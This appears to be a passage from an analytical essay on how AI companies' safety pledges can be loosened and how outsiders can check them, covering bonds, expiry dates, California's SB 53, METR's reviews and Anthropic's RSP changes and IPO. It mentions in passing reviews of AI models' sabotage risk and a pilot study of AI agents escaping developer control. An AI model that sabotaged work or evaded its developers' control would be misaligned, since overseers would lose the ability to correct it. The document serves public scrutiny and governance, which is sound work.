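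In Lohmann's model, the government never has to overrule the central banker, because the banker sees when it is about to and gives way just enough to prevent it. Independent approvers at an AI company might do the same, holding firm on ordinary requests and allowing a limited exception in an emergency. The company would get some flexibility without its chief executive deciding when it was needed.

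But approvers without shares can still depend on the company, which may choose them, control what they see, or persuade them that a refusal would destroy it. A veto also gives little protection if the people using it cannot withstand the reaction, as happened at OpenAI. Four members of its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, including three independent directors who held no equity. Almost all the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them with shares they had been expecting to sell, and Altman was back within a week.

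### Expiry dates

If a pledge has an expiry date, the company must decide publicly whether to renew it when that date arrives. A company that no longer believes in the pledge can let it lapse without breaking its word. The fixed date also makes the timing of a change easier to interpret, since the company cannot delay the decision until a funding round is complete or a launch is near.

The company could still set the expiry date just before it expects the pledge to matter. A two-year promise to pause provides no safety if nobody expects dangerous models for three years. Expiry dates are safer on exceptions than on the pledge itself. If a company lowers a safeguard because of a reckless rival, the old requirement should return after, say, six months unless the company shows that the rival is still a threat.

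Under the second RSP, Anthropic would review and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, a mild form of renewal. Experience with legislation suggests that renewal can become routine. The US Congress attached expiry dates to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

### Money held in bond

A bond is the most direct way to create Lohmann's price. The company deposits money with an independent body and loses it if it loosens the pledge without meeting the agreed conditions. If a necessary pause would cost $4 billion in lost profit, a $5 billion bond would remove the commercial reason to avoid pausing, but the company could still break the pledge in an emergency by forfeiting the money. Depositing shares instead of cash would help the penalty keep up with the profit at stake as the company grows. One per cent of a company is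 worth $3.8 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and $15 billion at $1.5 trillion.

No frontier AI company appears to have posted a bond of this kind, but US law has required coal companies to post bonds since 1977 to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Some states let large companies "self-bond", which meant the state relied on the company's financial strength instead of a deposit. Several of the biggest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. An AI company's bond would similarly be useless if it were only the company's own promise to pay, or if the money went to a foundation that its founders controlled.

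A financial penalty for breaking a promise can also make breaking it seem acceptable. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the extra time as something they could buy. A company that had forfeited its bond might likewise feel that it owed nobody an explanation, so it should also have to make the kind of admission that METR suggested.

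### Whether strict pledges distort judgement

The main objection to strict pledges is that they can make a company less safe. Karnofsky saw enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models were below the later thresholds, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew effort away from less glamorous security work that would have protected against many more threats. When staff consider a requirement unreasonable, he expects them to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose, and perhaps to turn against safety rules in general.

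This is a good argument against promising particular safeguards years ahead. Nobody in 2023 knew which security measures would matter most in 2026, and a bond tied to the wrong measure would have made the mistake more expensive to correct. But notice periods, published forecasts and outside approval require much less foresight. A company can promise 90 days' notice of any loosening without knowing what its rules should be in 2028.

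The pressure on risk assessment is harder to remove, because a finding that triggers costly action will always be unwelcome. Drafters can limit this pressure by letting the company override the rule for a set penalty. Suppose an unbreakable rule would require a pause costing the company $20 million if its assessors found danger. If the company could instead override the rule by paying $5 million, the finding would cost it at most $5 million, so the assessors would be under less pressure to avoid it. But a lower penalty also makes the company more likely to continue despite the danger, so the drafters have to balance candour against restraint.

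They can ease that conflict by making the first consequence of a finding small and automatic, such as a two-week halt and a published explanation, and requiring a separate decision for longer delays. They can also give the assessment to people whose pay and careers do not depend on the answer. Karnofsky's experience supports writing pledges this way, but it does not justify leaving every future decision to the company. Discretion also distorts judgment, because leaders who are free to continue will find it easier to believe that continuing is safe.

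## What companies disclose and who can check it

Notice periods, forecasts and penalties only help if outsiders can check whether a company kept to them. Until 2026, outsiders knew mostly what companies chose to disclose. California now requires the largest developers to publish some of this information, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules.

### What the law makes companies publish

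The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

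The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a "material modification", so the company is the first to decide whether a change counts. Some of the most suspicious edits have been small, such as a reworded footnote. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a paragraph about competition might be enough.

The ban on false statements may be more useful. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Executives who have sincerely talked themselves into a convenient belief might therefore escape liability, but only if the belief was also reasonable.

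Much of the required information goes only to the state. Every three months by default, companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries of the incidents, starting in 2027. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could use that text to establish what a company knew when it changed a rule.

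Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026, so embarrassment is probably the stronger deterrent.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These provisions do not cover a finance employee who knows that the company decided a safety question based on a sales forecast, although California's general whistleblower law might. Weakening a voluntary pledge for money does not in itself breach SB 53,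 so even a protected employee may have nothing to report under the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act follows California's approach. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a framework | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Similar to California | Log how and why the framework changed, and give regulators the full text within five business days |
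| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

European regulators see more than the public does because a company that signs the Code may publish a summary of its framework instead of the full text. The EU's fine increases with the company's size, which makes it a stronger deterrent than American fines.

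### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

A company can meet the Californian and European requirements in a single document. METR (2025) published a template that combines them, with sections for the events that trigger an update and for a log of changes. Anthropic instead keeps its legal commitments separate from its best-known safety policy.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the law would formalise practices the company already followed, such as its RSP. Shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements and said the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". It also said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning these practices as competition intensified. About two months later, Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment, which was in the voluntary RSP.

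SB 53's duty to justify changes may apply to the RSP, depending on how one reads the law. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP well. A regulator could argue that a company cannot avoid the duty by calling the document something else. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework, that it has published one, and that the RSP concerns rarer and more extreme dangers. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in the RSP for harms such as existential threats. The second reading seems more likely, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

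The answer would have made little difference to the disclosure in February 2026, because Anthropic published a long justification on the day of the change. It matters more for compliance. California can fine Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework but, on Anthropic's reading, not merely for breaking the RSP. The ban on false statements still applies to both documents, since it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. But withdrawing a promise does not make it false, so the attorney general would have to show that the promise misled people when the company made it.

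The separation may also have an innocent purpose. The compliance framework covers radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks, none of which is a risk category in version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic may have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP partly because the compliance framework covered them, which would help explain an edit that puzzled Williams and Freund. But Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework contains nothing binding on models used inside the company is serious. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks from such models, but lets the developer decide how strong its commitments are.

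OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, its Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded an edit to it on 6 July that removed a title line and added the word "Loading". Trackers like this make it harder for a company to change a public document unnoticed, but they cannot show whether the company follows it.

### What outside reviewers have seen

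Outside reviewers can check more because companies let them read private material. METR has done the most of this work at Anthropic. For a pilot, METR (2025) received a full report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, a draft of the company's internal critique, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text, including five passages left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

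METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions, considering how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. This helps readers who will never see that text, because someone without a stake in the company has judged whether it matters.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising the argument, which does not show that the conclusion is false. But Anthropic had relied on its own assessment to continue working and selling models, and the criticism appeared more than two months after the report. METR marked where it relied on private evidence.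 Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that this evidence included material from the earlier sabotage review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape their developers' control. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which private evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over its conclusions. METR also stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether confidentiality has hidden something that mattered,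 and the common method makes it easier to compare companies.

None of these reviews could stop a release. Under the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy does not require them to answer an outside reviewer's objections.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Anthropic selects its own reviewers, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice. Anthropic's July policy excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. Neither individual reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have such an interest or a close personal relationship with someone at Anthropic. A reviewer should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success.

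METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still needs companies' permission to do its best-known work, so it risks not being invited back if its reviews are harsh. It also helped develop the kind of policy it is now reviewing.

A company that chooses which reviews to publish can make even an honest review less informative. Suppose a reviewer endorses a sound risk report 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the report is sound. Now suppose the company privately consults three such reviewers, whose judgements are independent, and publishes a favourable review if it gets one. It will almost always get at least one endorsement for a sound report, but it will also get one for an unsound report about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A published endorsement is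 then only about 1.5 times as likely if the report is sound. A company can avoid this by naming its reviewer before sharing the report and committing to publish whatever the reviewer finds.

The RSP requires a full outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses" the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met this threshold because of its expected progress, but it had also judged that its newest model did not meet it. Read literally, the policy may therefore not require a review, even though the company has announced the development the threshold was meant to detect. Anthropic could remove the doubt by saying that its next Risk Report will get a full review in any case.

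### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company may also notice what its reports leave out. *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported Anthropic's 15 October announcement that it had given METR "employee-level access". The access was a first step towards the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised in September, an idea Altman and Musk had both supported.

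Such access would help most with questions that outsiders cannot answer from published text. An evaluator could see when managers first discussed weakening a rule, whether the sales team attended the meeting, and whether a safety team got the computing power it was promised. But access to documents does not guarantee freedom to investigate. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace that autumn, the company dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders should therefore ask who sets the evaluators' questions, who can remove the evaluators, and whether the evaluators may report a concern directly to regulators.

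Legislation could settle these points, but a weak law might preserve the problem. In a critique of Anthropic's draft bill, Mowshowitz noted that an evaluator the company picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The company would have less influence over the evaluator's selection and pay if a government agency assigned the evaluator and paid for the work from a levy on the whole industry.

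### Who can block a change from within

Two companies have bodies meant to protect the mission from commercial pressure. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses directors and can remove up to three of them, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic* reported in November. The Trust also has a say over some Risk Reports, but the board only has to consult it about changes to the RSP.

Trustees who choose most of the directors could still influence such changes. According to Parallax, an anonymous blog, directors chosen by the trustees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. If that is right, the trust had chosen at most half of the directors who approved version 3.0 seven weeks earlier.

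Outsiders know little about how the trust uses its powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and thought it should at least request one for the next report. METR reviewed part of the August report anyway, so the trustees may have considered a request unnecessary. They may also have changed company decisions in private. A short annual statement of how often the trust objected, and how often the company changed its decision in response, would help outsiders tell an influential trust from a passive one.

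Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a special arrangement, and they would keep control even if their stake fell to 10% of the company. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but ordinary investors also cannot restrain the founders if the founders' own priorities drift.

OpenAI's equivalent is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, OpenAI agreed that the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

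These undertakings are harder for the company to revise than an internal policy, because public officials monitor them and could go to court. Their weak point is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and may find it hard to set aside in one meeting what was said in the other. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board but can observe the business board's meetings.

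No public record appears to show the committee ordering OpenAI to stop a release. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September 2026. It could show whether the committee matters by disclosing who proposed and approved those pauses. Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It spent years seeking a more independent legal structure within Google but did not get one.

### Anthropic's share offering as a source of evidence

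A company that sells shares to the public has unusually strong reasons to be accurate. Under American law, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly. The legal protection that listed companies usually have for their forecasts does not cover an initial public offering.

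Anthropic's filing was meant to inform investors, though it also disclosed new information, including the statement about automated research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that about 30% of the document concerns risks, which appear mainly as possible costs to Anthropic. The company warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

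SB 53 and securities law protect different people. SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage that counts towards a catastrophe, while shareholder lawsuits mainly seek compensation for such a fall. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard and its shares rose, investors would have no loss to sue over, even if the public was in greater danger.

Liability also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, since they are more often sued for omitting a risk than for listing too many. Listing a risk shows that the company has thought of it, but not how likely the company thinks it is or whether the company would give up revenue to avoid it.

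Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how AI harms other people. It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The statement would draw partly on a register of AI harms that he helped to create. He is therefore promoting his own project, but the gap he identifies is real. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says the company describes its efforts more than their results. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

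### What public officials asked for

Some officials tried to use Anthropic's IPO to get more information. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Amodei to postpone it. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reported that he cited growing concerns about safety and security. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that he wanted the company to first resolve questions about its governance, safety and pace of development.

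Levine had less leverage than his office suggests. The funds manage about $330 billion, but 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, citing CNBC, put their existing exposure to Anthropic at less than $10 million, about 0.003% of the total. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had contacted him but gave no outcome. METR's new access became public the same week, but it fulfilled an earlier promise and was not necessarily a response to him. Anthropic went ahead with the offering about five weeks later.

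Just before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney's *Anthropic* described three requests in the letter. First, the officials asked Anthropic to explain how it would manage the existential dangers it warns about. Second, they asked it to give shareholders more power to hold its leaders to account, set an end date for the founders' special rights, and disclose more about how the trust works. Third, they asked it to publish reports on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profit. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter publicly before trading began.

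The request for more shareholder power could work against the mission, because many shareholders would probably prefer faster growth. The request for figures on delays is the most useful for distinguishing updating from drift. Outsiders can only guess what Anthropic lost by its November training delay, but the figures the officials wanted would let them compare that loss with what the company gained in reputation.

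### A one-page notice of change

Companies could collect most of this information on a one-page form whenever they revise a safety pledge. The form below has nine entries, and the middle column is filled in for version 3.0 of the RSP using public sources.

| Entry | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, subject to an escape clause for reckless or less careful rivals | Complete |
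| New text | Anthropic must delay only if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not | Complete |
| Evidence and its date | RAND's report on security, May 2024; ambiguous biology tests, 2025; little federal action, from January 2025 | Partial: Anthropic did not say which evidence was decisive, or when |
| Forecast | A careful developer might pause while others carried on, which "looks likely enough" to prepare for | Partial: no probability or date |
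| Commercial effect | | **Blank** |
| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic had raised $30 billion twelve days earlier, and many employees owned shares | **Blank** for the people who made the decision |
| Approvers | The policy calls for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, and for the board to approve them after consulting the trust | Partial: no votes, and no record of the trust's advice |
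| Dissent | Karnofsky says that getting the rewrite through took a year of hard work | Partial: no objections or names |
| What would reverse it | Rivals' safeguards or a clear lead could bring back a duty to delay | Partial: no condition for restoring the general pledge |

Anthropic published more about this change than most companies do about theirs, but an outsider can still complete only two of the nine entries. Two of the blank entries concern money. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but did not estimate how much revenue the old pledge had put at risk.

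Anthropic could fill the gaps without revealing trade secrets. It could give the commercial effect as a range, such as less than $1 billion or more than $10 billion, based on the longest pause it thought the old policy might require. It could state how many approvers held shares and whether the trust supported the change. Dissenters could remain anonymous, as long as they wrote or approved the summary of their objections. An evaluator with employee-level access could then compare the notice with the minutes and internal forecasts.

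A company that has drifted from its mission could fill in the form too, and its lawyers might make every entry bland. Short entries with dates and numbers would make this harder, as would requiring later notices to report how earlier forecasts turned out. If a company said it was loosening a rule because rivals were six months behind, readers could check six months later whether the rivals had caught up. Companies should also file a notice when they tighten a rule, because readers couldn't judge whether a company's changes usually favour it if the notices recorded only loosened rules.
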